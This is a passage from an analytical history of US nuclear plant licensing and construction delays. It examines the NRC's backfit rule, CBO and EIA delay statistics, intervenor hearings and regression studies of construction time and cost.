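Regulators hardly ever invoked the backfit rule. GAO found a single case, in 1973, when the AEC ordered improvements to the Indian Point 1 reactor near New York City and the owner closed the reactor rather than pay for them. *Backfitting* (Tourtellotte, 1982), a proposal from the head of the NRC's Regulatory Reform Task Force, draws on a Senate staff study to give several reasons. Utilities usually complied as soon as the NRC told them a change was coming, because a formal order could lead to a public hearing. Staff also introduced requirements while reviewing one reactor's license, sometimes with little involvement from senior officials,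 and then applied them to every later reactor they reviewed. Since the NRC did not label these changes as backfits, nobody had to show that they met the rule's test.

The NRC knew about this problem before Three Mile Island. In January 1979, its staff wrote a paper on how new requirements came about, but the accident two months later diverted attention from it. In 1981, after interviewing 12 utilities, NRC managers concluded that the pace of new requirements had become a possible safety problem. Utilities said they were putting off major maintenance to meet the NRC's deadlines. Late that year, the NRC set up a committee of senior managers to review proposed requirements that would affect many plants.

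Tourtellotte wanted to go further. Under the 1982 proposal, NRC staff could have required a backfit only if the plant would otherwise be substantially riskier than the NRC had estimated when approving it, and only if the change was needed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The rule the NRC adopted in 1985 was less strict. It kept the requirement for a substantial increase in protection, but added that the benefits had to justify the cost. It also widened the definition of a backfit to include new staff interpretations of existing regulations. Even after 1981, staff had kept introducing changes without the required analysis, partly because they disagreed about what a backfit was.

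A federal appeals court struck down the new rule in 1987 after a challenge by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. The court held that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what level of safety was adequate, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The NRC amended the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it in July 1989. Under the revised rule, as described in the NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines*, the staff must show that a change beyond adequate protection would make the plant substantially safer and that the improvement is worth the cost. They do not have to consider cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements, but they must still document their reasons.

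These reforms came too late for most of the plants begun around 1970. By December 1985, two months after the first revision took effect, 86 reactors were operating and 33 were still under construction.

### Needless tightening or real hazards

The industry complained that NRC staff imposed changes arbitrarily, and that some changes did little or nothing for safety. Its best example may be a 1977 guide on testing diesel generators, which supply emergency power if a plant loses its outside electricity. Before 1977, utilities only had to start their generators once a month. The guide called for bringing them to full power within ten seconds. If a generator failed more than once in 100 tests, the utility had to test it every two weeks, and further failures could mean tests every three days. Some utilities thought they had to start the engines cold. The tests wore the generators out, and in 1983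 an NRC technical committee concluded that their overall effect was "to degrade safety".

Some changes were merely unnecessary. NRC staff had two utilities spend about $100,000 per plant on instruments to monitor the level of a chemical that helps control the chain reaction. In 1984, the agency concluded that the accidents the instruments were meant to detect posed no significant risk to the public. The chairman of its reform task force told GAO that some requirements had been "nice to have" rather than necessary. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more generally that when the NRC modified industry codes before adopting them, it almost always made them stricter, so builders often had to make each part as safe as anyone knew how. But improving one part can make another worse, so perfecting each one separately does not necessarily produce the best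 plant. The extra pipe supports, for example, got in the way of maintenance.

Regulators replied that experience, including the Browns Ferry fire and the Three Mile Island accident, had revealed dangers nobody had planned for. Tests could also reveal a hazard before it caused an accident. Some older reactors were surrounded by a large doughnut-shaped chamber, the torus, meant to capture radioactive steam. Between 1972 and 1974, analysts found that the torus might not withstand the forces of certain accidents, and in 1980 the NRC set criteria for modifying all 25 plants that had one. Officials from both the NRC and the industry told GAO that these modifications clearly improved safety, as did parts of the fire protection program. The Union of Concerned Scientists added that many backfits only brought plants up to standards already in force when they were licensed.

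GAO examined $343 million of spending that utilities had described as backfitting at seven plants, and sorted it by the reason for each change. About 35 percent went to address possible failures to comply with existing requirements, 23 percent to address possible flaws in approved designs, and 39 percent to add safety precautions beyond those the NRC had previously required. So more than a third of the spending was not for new standards, although part of that share paid for checks that found nothing wrong. The figures don't show whether the other changes were worth their cost, because the NRC had seldom estimated the benefits.

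Benson tested whether closer scrutiny made plants safer, using incident reports from 1984 to 2020. Reactors whose operating license reviews took 1 percent longer later reported about 0.4 percent fewer minor safety incidents per month, after accounting for the reactor's age and technical features and for economic and political conditions. Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the difference. The data also measure only how long each review took, so they can't show which of the changes made during it were useful.

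## Official delay records and licensing hearings

Ehrlich's CBO study is the closest thing to a direct count of what delayed US reactors. It sorted by cause the delays at 84 reactors under construction in August 1977, which averaged 26 months. NRC actions accounted for at most 173 of the 2,189 total months of delay, or about two months per reactor.

### How CBO divided the slippage

Each utility announced a fuel loading date when it received its construction permit. CBO assumed that the utility could not have finished before that date, so it counted every later revision as slippage. The NRC's monthly construction reports listed the revisions with a brief reason for each. If a reason was too vague, CBO telephoned the utility or the NRC. It later checked some of its classifications with randomly chosen utilities.

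CBO classified each delay by what the project lacked, such as workers, parts, money or government approval. If a utility postponed a plant because it no longer expected to need the electricity so soon, CBO attributed the delay to the changed demand forecast. CBO also looked separately at three groups of six reactors at different stages of construction.

| Cause of slippage | Months per reactor, all 84 | Share of total | Six reactors just begun | Six about 30% complete | Six nearly finished |
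|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed demand forecasts | 7.1 | 27% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Financing | 5.0 | 19% | 12.8 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Public sector | 4.9 | 19% | 7.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% | 1.0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Labor | 1.0 | 4% | 1.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Unknown | 2.3 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Total | 26.1 | 100% | 29.7 | 19.7 | 45.0 |

Government's share of the blame depends on which institutions are counted. Regulatory delay, the time lost to the NRC itself, accounts for 8 percent of the slippage. Institutional delay, which also includes courts, state bodies and public votes, accounts for 416 months, or 19 percent. Economic delay, which combines financing and demand, accounts for 1,015 months, or 46 percent.

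Some delays could fit more than one category. In 1976, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction. Union Electric then deferred its two Callaway reactors because it could no longer finance them on schedule. CBO classified this as a public sector delay because a referendum had caused it, although the company's immediate problem was a lack of money. Such delays were rare but could be very long. Among the six reactors just begun, one lost 46 months to a state referendum and the other five had no public sector delay.

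Ehrlich wrote that about 80 percent of the slippage came from private decisions unrelated to the NRC. That is right for slippage with a known cause, but those decisions account for 72 percent of all slippage.

### How far to trust the count

Utilities supplied most of the explanations for the delays, and they had reasons to slant them. A company that had managed its project badly might prefer to blame the regulator or the economy. But a utility might also report a redesign as an ordinary engineering problem when a new NRC guide had prompted it. CBO concluded from short descriptions and telephone calls that the project management delays were unrelated to NRC actions.

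If the NRC had caused every month of delay attributed to project management, regulatory delay would rise from 8 to 26 percent of the total. Adding all the unexplained months would bring it to 35 percent, still less than economic delay. Regulation would account for more than half of the total only if it had also caused the financing delays.

A more basic problem is that the causes of delay overlapped. Duke Power postponed its Catawba reactors because it was short of money, but CBO noted that the NRC's review of their emergency cooling would have delayed them anyway. At Waterford 3 in Louisiana, the NRC contended that the utility had deliberately prolonged the safety review while it fought an antitrust case. In such cases, removing the recorded cause would have saved little time, because another cause would still have delayed the project. CBO's percentages describe what was holding up each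 project, and they can't be read as the time a reform would have saved.

The count also came more than a year and a half before the Three Mile Island accident, when the plants were only 27 percent complete on average. In the EIA data, plants begun in 1974 and 1975 eventually ran more than five years over their first estimates, so CBO probably saw less than half of the delay that plants of that age would accumulate.

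The rest may have had different causes. Economic delay made up about two-thirds of the slippage at the six reactors just begun, but only 3.4 of the 45 months at the six that were nearly finished. Labor, materials and project management accounted for 22 of those 45 months. Nearly a third of the slippage at these older plants had no recorded cause, because the NRC began collecting reasons only in 1974. Six reactors is a tiny sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a utility short of cash in 1974 would rather postpone a plant it had barely started than one on which it was already paying heavy interest.

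CBO's finding that economic delay was the largest category therefore applies best to plants that utilities had recently started as of the mid-1970s. For plants begun around 1970, it matters more what caused the problems that CBO classified as project management. If crews were redoing work because the rules had changed, CBO attributed too little of the delay to the NRC.

### Whether regulation caused the economic delays

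Regulation could have caused financing delays indirectly, if investors avoided nuclear utilities because they expected the NRC to keep changing its requirements. Some investors were wary. In 1976, a New York brokerage firm urged caution about nuclear securities, citing safety, waste storage and the reprocessing of used fuel.

CBO considered this possibility and largely rejected it. It cited a study by New York State's utility commission, which found that a utility's choice of coal or nuclear fuel had no effect on the price investors paid for its securities. Investors cared about dividends, the utility's rate of return and the attitude of its state commission. CBO also noted that utilities delayed at least 19 reactors at 11 sites for financial reasons between September and November 1974. Capital was scarce throughout the economy that year, and Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, had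 failed to pay a quarterly dividend. Uncertainty about NRC rules had built up over years, so it doesn't easily explain so many delays within a few months.

This is good evidence that regulation did not set off the financing crisis, but regulation may still have made it worse. The New York study compared what investors would pay for securities and did not measure how much money each utility had to raise. If new requirements made a plant more expensive, its owner had to borrow more and was more exposed when lenders pulled back.

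Delays attributed to demand may have a similar connection to regulation. Cohen observed in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) that a utility ordering a reactor had to forecast demand 10 to 12 years ahead, which became almost impossible after the 1973 oil embargo. Slow licensing made a large error more likely by lengthening the forecast, but the error itself came from higher energy prices and slower growth in electricity use.

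A month lost to economic delay also differs from a month lost waiting for a permit. Postponing a plant may save money if customers don't need the electricity yet, but it risks exposing the unfinished plant to new requirements.

### What held up construction permits

Ehrlich studied licensing in a separate sample of 24 projects that received construction permits between July 1974 and December 1977. On average, their reviews ran 10 months past the NRC's 21-month target.

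Most of the delays had technical causes. Eight projects were delayed by questions about basic reactor design, usually the emergency cooling system. Geological and earthquake issues delayed seven projects, and radiation containment issues delayed six. Hearings or intervenors delayed six, slow paperwork or data delayed five, and government bodies outside the NRC delayed three. Many projects had several of these problems. Only one was late because the utility had reconsidered its need for power.

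Ehrlich attributed about six months of delay to technical questions and about six to public participation. These add up to more than 10 months because intervenors often raised the same technical questions that the staff were studying. The public participation estimate is weaker. If it is an average over all 24 projects, and hearings delayed only six of them, those six must have lost about two years each. Ehrlich's explanation may be that utilities and the NRC settled many objections informally, which took time but didn't add to the count of projects delayed by hearings.

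Some of the delays came from agencies repeating each other's work. Farmers near the LaSalle site in Illinois raised environmental objections before a state commission in 1971, and a federal licensing board heard many of the same objections in 1973, which added six months. In New York, the state's review of the proposed Jamesport reactor took three years and required more material than the NRC's.

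Review times can also include delays that the utility chose. Permits for the 12 reactors whose applications the AEC accepted in 1971 took an average of 42 months. Four of the 12 were the Harris reactors in North Carolina, whose owner had postponed them because demand was weak, which also delayed their safety review. Permits took 76 months for those four and an average of about 25 months for the other eight.

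Ehrlich estimated that new legislation could address about a third of all the delay in licensing and construction. Even that would require the NRC to approve standard designs and then leave them unchanged, which CBO thought unlikely while more than 100 safety issues remained unresolved.

### How much time hearings added

The public hearing before the construction permit was opponents' main chance to slow a plant down. Cohen examined AEC and NRC licensing decisions from 1966 to 1978. Of 92 construction permit cases resolved before 1977, 18 percent had no opposition and 33 percent involved well-funded intervenors. The rest mostly involved neighbors or state governments, many of whom did little more than attend.

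A full intervention cost opponents hundreds of thousands of dollars in lawyers and expert witnesses. Licensing boards also discarded many complaints before the hearing began. One group submitted 223 issues against the McGuire plant in North Carolina, and the board accepted about a dozen.

To estimate how much time the objections added, Cohen used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors at once. The model was

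months to permit = 15.1 + effect of the year + effects of the issues raised,

where 15.1 months is the estimate for an uncontested application filed in 1966. The year effect captures changes that slowed every application, such as a larger workload and the environmental reviews that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The standard errors below show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Type of issue raised at the hearing | Extra months | Standard error |
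|---|---|---|
| Accidents, including emergency cooling | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security plans | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Form of the environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety in normal operation | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Technical environmental questions | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Hearing procedure | −3.7 | 2.9 |

Procedural disputes do not appear to have lengthened licensing cases, which suggests that opponents were not gaining time through legal maneuvers. The estimated effect of these disputes on case length is slightly negative and could easily be zero, even though almost all the cases with well-funded intervenors included them. The long cases were the ones in which accidents were an issue.

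For applications filed in 1970, the model predicts 29 months for an uncontested case and 40 months for one in which intervenors raised accident safety. Five uncontested cases actually averaged 30 months, and six contested cases averaged 40. A sixth uncontested case, Hope Creek in New Jersey, took 57 months because the AEC had found its first site too close to a large population. Problems other than opposition also delayed some of the slowest cases. Forked River, also in New Jersey, had no opponents but took 37 months, largely because the AEC needed 26 months to assemble a licensing board. Limerick in Pennsylvania took 51 months, mainly because a river commission had not yet approved its supply of cooling water.

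The regression can't show that the objections caused the delay. A reactor with a doubtful emergency cooling system would attract objections, but it would also need a longer staff review even if nobody objected. The extra 11 months are best read as an upper estimate of how long accident-related objections delayed a typical project. Those months also came before the construction permit, so they added little to construction time.

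Lawsuits could delay plants that nobody had opposed. In July 1976, a federal appeals court threw out the NRC's method of assessing the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, and the NRC stopped issuing permits and licenses for about three months. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978. The pause delayed the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville plant, which had no private intervenors but took 32 months to get a permit. Congress's auditors judged that about seven of those months were unnecessary. They blamed the court ruling for three and slow administration for the rest. For example, the NRC took 33 days to publish a short, routine notice, and the licensing board took more than a year to set up and begin the hearing.

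### What the objections changed

Intervenors rarely changed the plants they opposed. In the 103 disputes over safety or the environment that Cohen tabulated, the boards ruled against the intervenors in 87, ordered monitoring or tests in seven, and ordered minor changes in three. Intervenors won major victories in four, all on environmental matters.

Even a major victory for a plant's opponents might not affect construction. At Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, the Environmental Defense Fund established that the AEC had to consider whether energy conservation could replace a new reactor. The licensing board considered this and still approved the reactor, reasoning that the utility could use it to replace older plants if demand fell short. Soon afterward, the utility announced a one-year delay because demand was lower than expected.

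The boards treated all 18 accident objections as questions about general NRC rules, which an individual case could not settle, so they never ruled on the substance of the objections. Critics of the hearings could fairly say that the disputes linked to the longest delays led to no changes in the plants concerned. Cohen concluded instead that the boards could have excluded these issues at the start but allowed discussion because the NRC itself was unsure about accident safety. Cohen also suggested that staff prepared their reviews more carefully when they expected a challenge.

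Objections had more influence on rules for later plants. Ehrlich credits intervenors with first raising several problems common to many reactors, including the reliability of emergency cooling and the tendency of fuel pellets to shrink. When a utility claimed in 1974 that intervenors had nothing to contribute, the AEC's own appeal board replied that the claim had "no foundation in fact".

Some objections that the boards dismissed turned out to be right. Ellyn Weiss, a lawyer for the Union of Concerned Scientists, described one in Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works hearings, published as *Nuclear Powerplant Licensing Delays and the Impact of the Sholly Versus NRC* (1981). Opponents of the Black Fox plant in Oklahoma had argued that a serious accident could start in equipment the NRC did not class as important to safety. The board rejected the idea as incredible, but the Three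 Mile Island accident later began with failures in such equipment. In another of Weiss's examples, an appeal board raised the possibility that turbines at North Anna in Virginia might crack, and inspectors later found cracks at the first refueling. According to Weiss, the plant did not lose a day of operation because of that inquiry.

These examples come from an opponent of the industry, and nobody has compiled a matching list of objections that only wasted time. Still, they show that a tally of rulings understates what the hearings contributed to safety. In the Black Fox case, the board heard a valid warning and did not act on it, so the delay brought no benefit.

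### Finished plants waiting for licenses

Hearings on construction permits delayed plants before building had started. After Three Mile Island, the concern was that finished plants would stand idle while their owners waited for operating licenses. The accident had drawn NRC staff away from licensing, and NRC briefing slides also listed other causes of delay: a partial hiring freeze, the loss of experienced staff to other offices, and unplanned work such as the hearing on restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

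Congress asked for monthly reports on the problem. In January, *NRR Monthly Status Report to Congress* (Dircks, 1981) listed six reactors that the NRC expected to license after their completion. Their waits for full-power licenses totaled 31 months. The staff warned that hearings had been running longer than the staff had assumed, and within weeks the NRC's forecast had grown to about 90 months at 12 plants. The president of Duke Power told the Senate subcommittee that the delays would cost between $2.7 billion and $3.6 billion.

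If the forecast had come true, the average wait would have been seven and a half months. Leaving a finished plant idle that long is costly, but the wait would have been only about 6 percent of the 11 years that construction was taking.

Weiss doubted that the waits would be as long as the NRC forecast. The forecasts depended on utilities' expected completion dates, which had nearly always been too early. Weiss expected many of the months that the NRC predicted as licensing delay to turn out to be construction time. Senator Steve Symms, who favored faster licensing, had noticed the same weakness. He worried that the NRC would appear to be solving the problem when it had only revised the completion dates.

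Eighteen months later, *NRC Monthly Status Report to Congress* (Palladino, 1982) put the total expected delay at seven months, with five at Shoreham in New York, one at LaSalle 1, and one at Summer 1 in South Carolina. The six reactors on the January 1981 list had fared as follows.

| Reactor | Forecast completion | Forecast full-power license | Forecast wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
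| McGuire 1 | January 1981 | June 1981 | 5 months | Off the list of delayed plants by July 1982 |
| Diablo Canyon 1 | March 1981 | January 1982 | 10 months | Engineers still rechecking the design in July 1982 |
| San Onofre 2 | July 1981 | May 1982 | 10 months | Low-power license in February 1982; full power approved that July |
| Summer 1 | October 1981 | November 1981 | 1 month | Completion expected at the end of July 1982, with a one-month wait |
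| Diablo Canyon 2 | October 1981 | January 1982 | 3 months | Low-power license in April 1985 |
| Zimmer | November 1981 | January 1982 | 2 months | No license by July 1982; board found emergency plans inadequate |

Weiss was right about several plants. Summer 1 was finished nine months late, and its expected wait was still one month. San Onofre 2 in California achieved its first chain reaction in the same month the NRC approved full power, so the final approval can hardly have delayed it much. LaSalle 1 was not on the January list because the NRC had expected to license it in May 1981, a month before its completion. It got its first license in April 1982. The NRC then kept it from producing power for about a month while inspectors investigated allegations of poor construction.

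The NRC had also sped up its procedures. *NRC Monthly Status Report to Congress* (Hendrie, 1981) described a rule change that would save two months in every operating license case with a hearing. The NRC (1981) also stopped reconsidering at this stage whether the plant should have been built somewhere else. But two months at each of 12 plants is only 24 months, and the forecast had fallen by more than 80 months. Much of the rest probably came from quicker staff reviews and later completion dates.

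Palladino's report lists recent schedule changes at seven reactors that together added 52 months to construction, including 20 months at Bellefonte 1 in Alabama. The NRC then expected licensing to cause seven months of delay across all plants.

That figure leaves out emergency planning, an important source of delay. After Three Mile Island, a plant needed workable plans for protecting people nearby in an emergency, and state governments and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helped prepare and judge them. The NRC reported possible delays from FEMA's reviews separately. Under the definitions used here, much of this time is institutional delay rather than regulatory delay, since the NRC could be ready to issue a license and still have to wait for others.

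Emergency planning caused some of the clearest cases of finished plants standing idle. The NRC recorded Salem 2 in New Jersey as complete in April 1980. By January 1981 its staff had finished the rest of their review, but Delaware and New Jersey still lacked adequate emergency plans. The NRC approved full power in about May 1981, some 13 months after completion. There was no hearing, because nobody had contested the license. Limerick 1 was in a similar position in 1985. Its owner was ready to go beyond 5 percent power on March 22, according to the *NRC Quarterly Status Report to Congress* (Roberts, 1985). The licensing board did not issue a decision on emergency planning until May, and the reactor was still shut down in early July.

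Waits of this kind are easy to measure because the plant is complete and lacks only a license. New requirements could cause longer delays during construction, and the monthly reports would have counted that time as construction. A utility that expected its license to be late also had less reason to pay overtime to finish early. The small waits in the NRC's reports mean there was no long queue of finished plants sitting idle, but they don't show how much of the 52 months of new construction delay came from the NRC's requirements.

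## Statistical studies of construction time

Delay records depend on someone naming a cause for each lost month. Regression, the method Cohen used for licensing cases, is another way to look for causes. Analysts have used it to estimate how much construction time varies with a plant's size, location, start date and other features.

A regression compares plants with one another, so it cannot detect a cause that affected them all equally. If changing rules had doubled every plant's construction time, a regression could still find reasons why some plants took longer than others, such as size or management, but it would miss the effect of the rules. It could detect that effect only if it was larger for some plants, such as those begun later. A link between a feature and a long construction time also doesn't prove that the feature caused it.

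### EIA's equation for construction time

EIA applied this method to 70 reactors that had opened or were due to open by the end of 1985. Its equation has the form

ln(construction time) = constant + 0.732 × ln(size) + effects of the other features,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With logarithms on both sides, the 0.732 is a relationship between percentages, so a reactor with 1 percent more capacity took about 0.73 percent longer to build. The table gives the results for most of the features.

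| Feature | Associated change in construction time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent more capacity | +0.73% | 0.19 |
| In the East or Midwest, compared with the West | +2% | 10 |
| In the South or Southwest, compared with the West | +2% | 10 |
| Type of cooling system | +1% | 7 |
| First or only reactor at the site | −4% | 6 |
| Utility managed construction itself | +14% | 15 |
| Construction began a year later | +1.5% | 1 |

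Size is the only feature with a clear effect. EIA also found no clear link between construction time and the constructor's experience.

The other results are too imprecise to rule out large effects. For utilities that managed their own construction, the data are consistent with building times from about 15 percent shorter to about 50 percent longer. EIA had reasons to expect either, because such a utility could control the site more closely but also knew when it no longer needed the plant so soon and could slow the work down.

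The equation accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in construction times, and its predictions are typically off by about a quarter. Bechtel began building both Trojan in Oregon and Limerick 1 in Pennsylvania in 1970. They were similar in size, at 1,130 and 1,055 megawatts, so the equation predicts similar construction times, but Trojan took just over six years and Limerick 1 took about 15.

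One possible reason for such gaps is demand for electricity, which the equation leaves out. EIA looked for data on how fast each utility expected demand to grow relative to its capacity, but couldn't get them for all the plants. The omission is serious because changed demand forecasts were the largest single cause of slippage in the CBO count. EIA also tested whether construction times differed in states that let utilities charge customers for unfinished plants, and found no clear difference.

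### How much plant size explains

According to the equation, a plant 25 percent larger took about 18 percent longer to build, because 1.25 raised to the power 0.732 is 1.18. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of growth in reactor size. Reactors completed in 1970 averaged 604 megawatts and those due in 1983 averaged 1,105, or 1.83 times as much. Raising 1.83 to the power 0.732 gives 1.56, so the larger plants would be expected to take about 56 percent longer. At that rate, a five-year project would have taken nearly eight years. CBO reported a slightly smaller increase, from 5 to 7.5 years.

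This seems to explain the whole slowdown, but the estimate is uncertain. Allowing for the standard error, the predicted increase could be anywhere from 24 to 95 percent. It also depends on which plants are included. The table applies five estimates to the same growth in size. One comes from Komanoff, whose 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* EIA reviewed.

| Estimate | Extra time for 1 percent more capacity | Predicted increase from 604 to 1,105 megawatts |
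|---|---|---|
| EIA, all 70 reactors | 0.73% | 56% |
| EIA, separate time trends before and after 1972 | 0.77% | 59% |
| EIA, reactors opened before 1979 | 0.50% | 35% |
| EIA, reactors opened after 1979 | 0.47% | 32% |
| Komanoff, 49 reactors | 0.36% | 24% |

Much of the growth in size also happened before the slowdown that EIA measured. In its list, average capacity rose 11 percent, from 911 megawatts for plants begun in 1966–67 to 1,014 for those begun in 1970–71. The equation predicts that this would add about 8 percent to construction time, but construction time rose 45 percent between the two groups. Only three of the 75 plants listed were smaller than 750 megawatts, so the data contain little information about plants near the 604-megawatt average of 1970.

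Plant size may also be a proxy for other causes of delay. EIA suggested that large plants were harder to manage, had less productive crews, or received stricter regulatory scrutiny. Utilities may also have postponed large plants more often because these were more likely to leave them with spare capacity. If large plants were slow because they were hard to manage, building smaller ones would have helped. If they were slow because regulators were concerned about large reactors, both size and regulation contributed to the delay. If utilities were postponing them, crews might have been able to build them as quickly as small ones.

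EIA divided the reactors into two groups at 850 megawatts and found no clear effect of size within either group. It thought this was probably because the reactors clustered around two ranges, 800 to 850 megawatts and 1,000 to 1,100. If so, the overall estimate of size's effect comes largely from comparing two clusters of plants, which may have differed in other ways.

Utilities did not initially expect larger plants to take longer to build. EIA found no relationship between size and construction time in the estimates utilities made at the start of construction. It found one in the estimates they made when plants were 25 and 50 percent complete, but not in those made at 75 and 90 percent. EIA called this evidence inconclusive, but it considered the failure to allow for size the most important reason for the errors in the initial estimates.

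That can explain why utilities made larger errors for large plants, but small plants ran late too. Kewaunee in Wisconsin, one of the smallest at 535 megawatts, took about 78 months to build, while its owner had expected 54.

### The year construction began

In the main equation, each later starting year adds only 1.5 percent to construction time, and the true effect could be zero. That is surprisingly small, given that average construction times rose by 45 percent in about four years. The estimate is probably low because the equation fits a single trend to the whole period, while construction times first rose and then leveled off or fell.

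EIA therefore estimated separate trends for plants begun before 1972 and those begun from 1972 on. With the other features held constant, construction time rose by about 7 percent with each later starting year in the first group and fell by about 7 percent with each later starting year in the second.

The summary of EIA's report gives the earlier rise as about 3 percent a year, which does not match the report's table of coefficients. Elsewhere in the report, 3 percent is the annual rise in utilities' initial estimates, so that figure may have been used in the summary by mistake. A rate of 7 percent also fits the averages better. Four years of growth at 7 percent, combined with the increase in plant size, gives a rise of about 44 percent between the plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1970–71. At 3 percent, the rise would be only 22 percent. With the 7 percent rate, more than three-quarters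 of the slowdown between those groups is associated with the starting date and the rest with plant size.

The fall after 1972 is much less certain because the sample, like the averages, leaves out plants that finished late (here, after 1985). EIA got similar results when it added some plants with later completion dates, but it still excluded plants whose dates were uncertain, which probably included many of the slowest.

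The same problem affects EIA's comparison of reactors that opened before and after the beginning of 1979. In the later group, construction time fell by about 6 percent for each year later that construction began. EIA suggested that utilities might be learning to build faster or adjusting to regulation. However, a reactor begun in January 1968 could be in this group only if it took at least 11 years, and one begun in January 1976 only if it took 10 years or less. Sorting the reactors this way would produce a downward trend even if utilities had not learned to build faster or adjusted to regulation.

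### Construction time and cost

In an analysis of 67 reactors, EIA also found that a 1 percent longer construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost per kilowatt. By this estimate, a plant that took 20 percent longer to build than a similar one cost about 25 percent more per kilowatt. Overnight cost excludes interest and price rises, so the slower plants must have used more labor, materials or equipment.

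EIA warned against concluding that the extra time itself raised the cost. Delay could raise costs directly if the constructor had to pay idle workers, rehire people it had let go, or cope with low morale. But a slow plant was also exposed to more rule changes, and a badly managed one could be both slow and expensive. Hurrying could also raise costs, through overtime and higher wages. EIA could not tell how much each factor mattered.

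Engineers expected larger plants to cost less per kilowatt. EIA found that a plant 25 percent larger cost about 12 percent less per kilowatt if it took no longer to build. But such a plant typically took 18 percent longer, and the extra time was associated with a 22 percent higher cost. With both effects combined, the larger plant cost about 7 percent more per kilowatt.

Robin Cantor and James Hewlett, two of the three main contributors to EIA's report, reached a similar conclusion in 1988. Canterbery's *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* reports that they found doubling a plant's size reduced overnight cost by 47 percent, but longer construction largely offset the saving. Komanoff found a reduction of 13 percent, which longer construction also largely offset.

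The University of Tennessee study *Power Plant Economy of Scale and Cost Trends* (Fisher, Paik and Schriver, 1986) warned that using construction time to explain cost can give wrong answers. One danger is simultaneity bias, which can arise when the outcome affects its supposed cause, or when both depend on something the equation leaves out. For example, a major redesign makes a plant both slower to build and more expensive. An equation with no measure of redesign will overstate how much the added time raised the cost.

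Whether larger plants appear to cost less per unit of capacity can depend on how a study treats construction time. EIA estimates that doubling a plant's capacity raises its total overnight cost by about 35 percent if construction time stays the same, but by nearly 150 percent if construction time grows with size as the equations predict. Fisher and colleagues left construction time out of their main equation and found that doubling capacity raised total cost, including interest, by about 92 percent, close to the 100 percent at which larger plants would have no cost advantage.

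To address this problem, EIA tried a method that lets cost and construction time influence each other. The estimated effects of size and construction time on cost both roughly doubled, but the added cost of longer construction still outweighed the savings from size. An earlier study by the economist Martin Zimmerman found that cost rose in proportion to construction time, according to Canterbery. These studies found that slower plants cost more, but they do not establish how much money faster construction would have saved.

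Fisher and colleagues also estimated that reactors completed after the Three Mile Island accident cost 33 percent more than those completed before it. They accounted for size, location, starting year and whether the reactor was the first at its site. But many of the slow reactors are again in the later group, and slow reactors tended to be expensive. Some of the 33 percent is therefore probably due to whatever had already made those reactors slow.

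### Why the studies could not isolate regulation

A plant begun in 1971 faced more rules than one begun in 1967, but the nuclear industry also had more experience by then, and some economists believed that productivity was declining across the construction industry. The starting date captures the combined effect of these changes.

EIA had no direct measure of regulation, so it tried two proxies from earlier studies: a weighted count of regulations and the total nuclear capacity the industry had built. Neither predicted cost or construction time better than the starting date did, because both rose steadily over time. When explanatory variables move together this closely (multicollinearity), a regression can estimate their combined effect but not their separate effects.

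The trend in construction time alone can't separate the effect of new rules from the effect of experience. Construction time would rise by about 7 percent a year if rules added 7 percent and experience made no difference, or if rules added 12 percent and experience took away about 5. Freezing the rules would save far more time in the second case. A flat trend would not prove that regulation was harmless either, because growing experience could have offset its effect.

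William Mooz of the Rand Corporation studied 62 reactors that received construction permits between 1966 and mid-1972. In his 1979 analysis, which EIA reviewed, the time from construction permit to operating license rose by about 4.5 months with each later permit year and by 3.5 months for each extra 100 megawatts. Mooz used the permit date to represent changes in regulation, but it would also capture anything else that changed over those years. Some of the increase may also reflect work that utilities used to do before getting their permits and later did afterward.

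Komanoff used the industry's total nuclear capacity instead, reasoning that regulators wrote new standards as the number of plants grew. Among 49 reactors, construction took longer as this total rose, even though the industry was gaining experience. Komanoff interpreted this as a kind of learning in reverse. But construction was about 7 percent faster when the architect-engineer had worked on twice as many reactors, and Mooz also found that experienced architect-engineers were faster.

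Komanoff preferred total capacity to the permit date partly because total capacity fit the cost data better. The better fit is weak evidence that regulation was the cause, since total capacity rose at the same time as the other changes of the 1970s.

A 1983 study by the consulting firm Applied Decision Analysis for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, compared three stand-ins for regulation: the date, total nuclear capacity and the number of regulations in effect. According to EIA's review, all three worked about equally well.

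The EPRI study had an advantage over EIA's because its regressions excluded plants that their owners had deliberately delayed by more than a little, which should have removed much of the economic delay. For plants begun before 1972, construction time varied with size, experience, region, the use of a cooling tower, and whether the site had more than one reactor. For later plants, only the number of reactors at the site and the variables standing in for regulation had a clear effect.

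That result probably doesn't show that regulation had become the dominant cause of delay. The EPRI study also found that construction times were falling for plants begun after 1972, as EIA notes, while the number of rules kept growing. If the stand-ins measured regulation, then more rules went with faster construction, which is hard to believe. They more likely reflected experience, or the absence of the slowest plants from the sample.

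The timing of the change around 1972 also fits more than one explanation. Canterbery reports that Radlauer, Bauman and Chapel attributed a shift in construction costs at about that time to an abrupt change in regulation. The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the interim criteria for emergency cooling both came in mid-1971, which supports this view. But plants begun in 1972 or 1973 were still cheap to postpone when the oil embargo and the capital shortage began.

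In a 1982 study of 41 plants, Zimmerman tried to separate the effect of the industry's experience from the effect of time. Both a constructor's own experience and the industry's appeared to reduce costs. EIA objected that the separate estimates were unreliable because the same equation included time and industry experience, which rose together.

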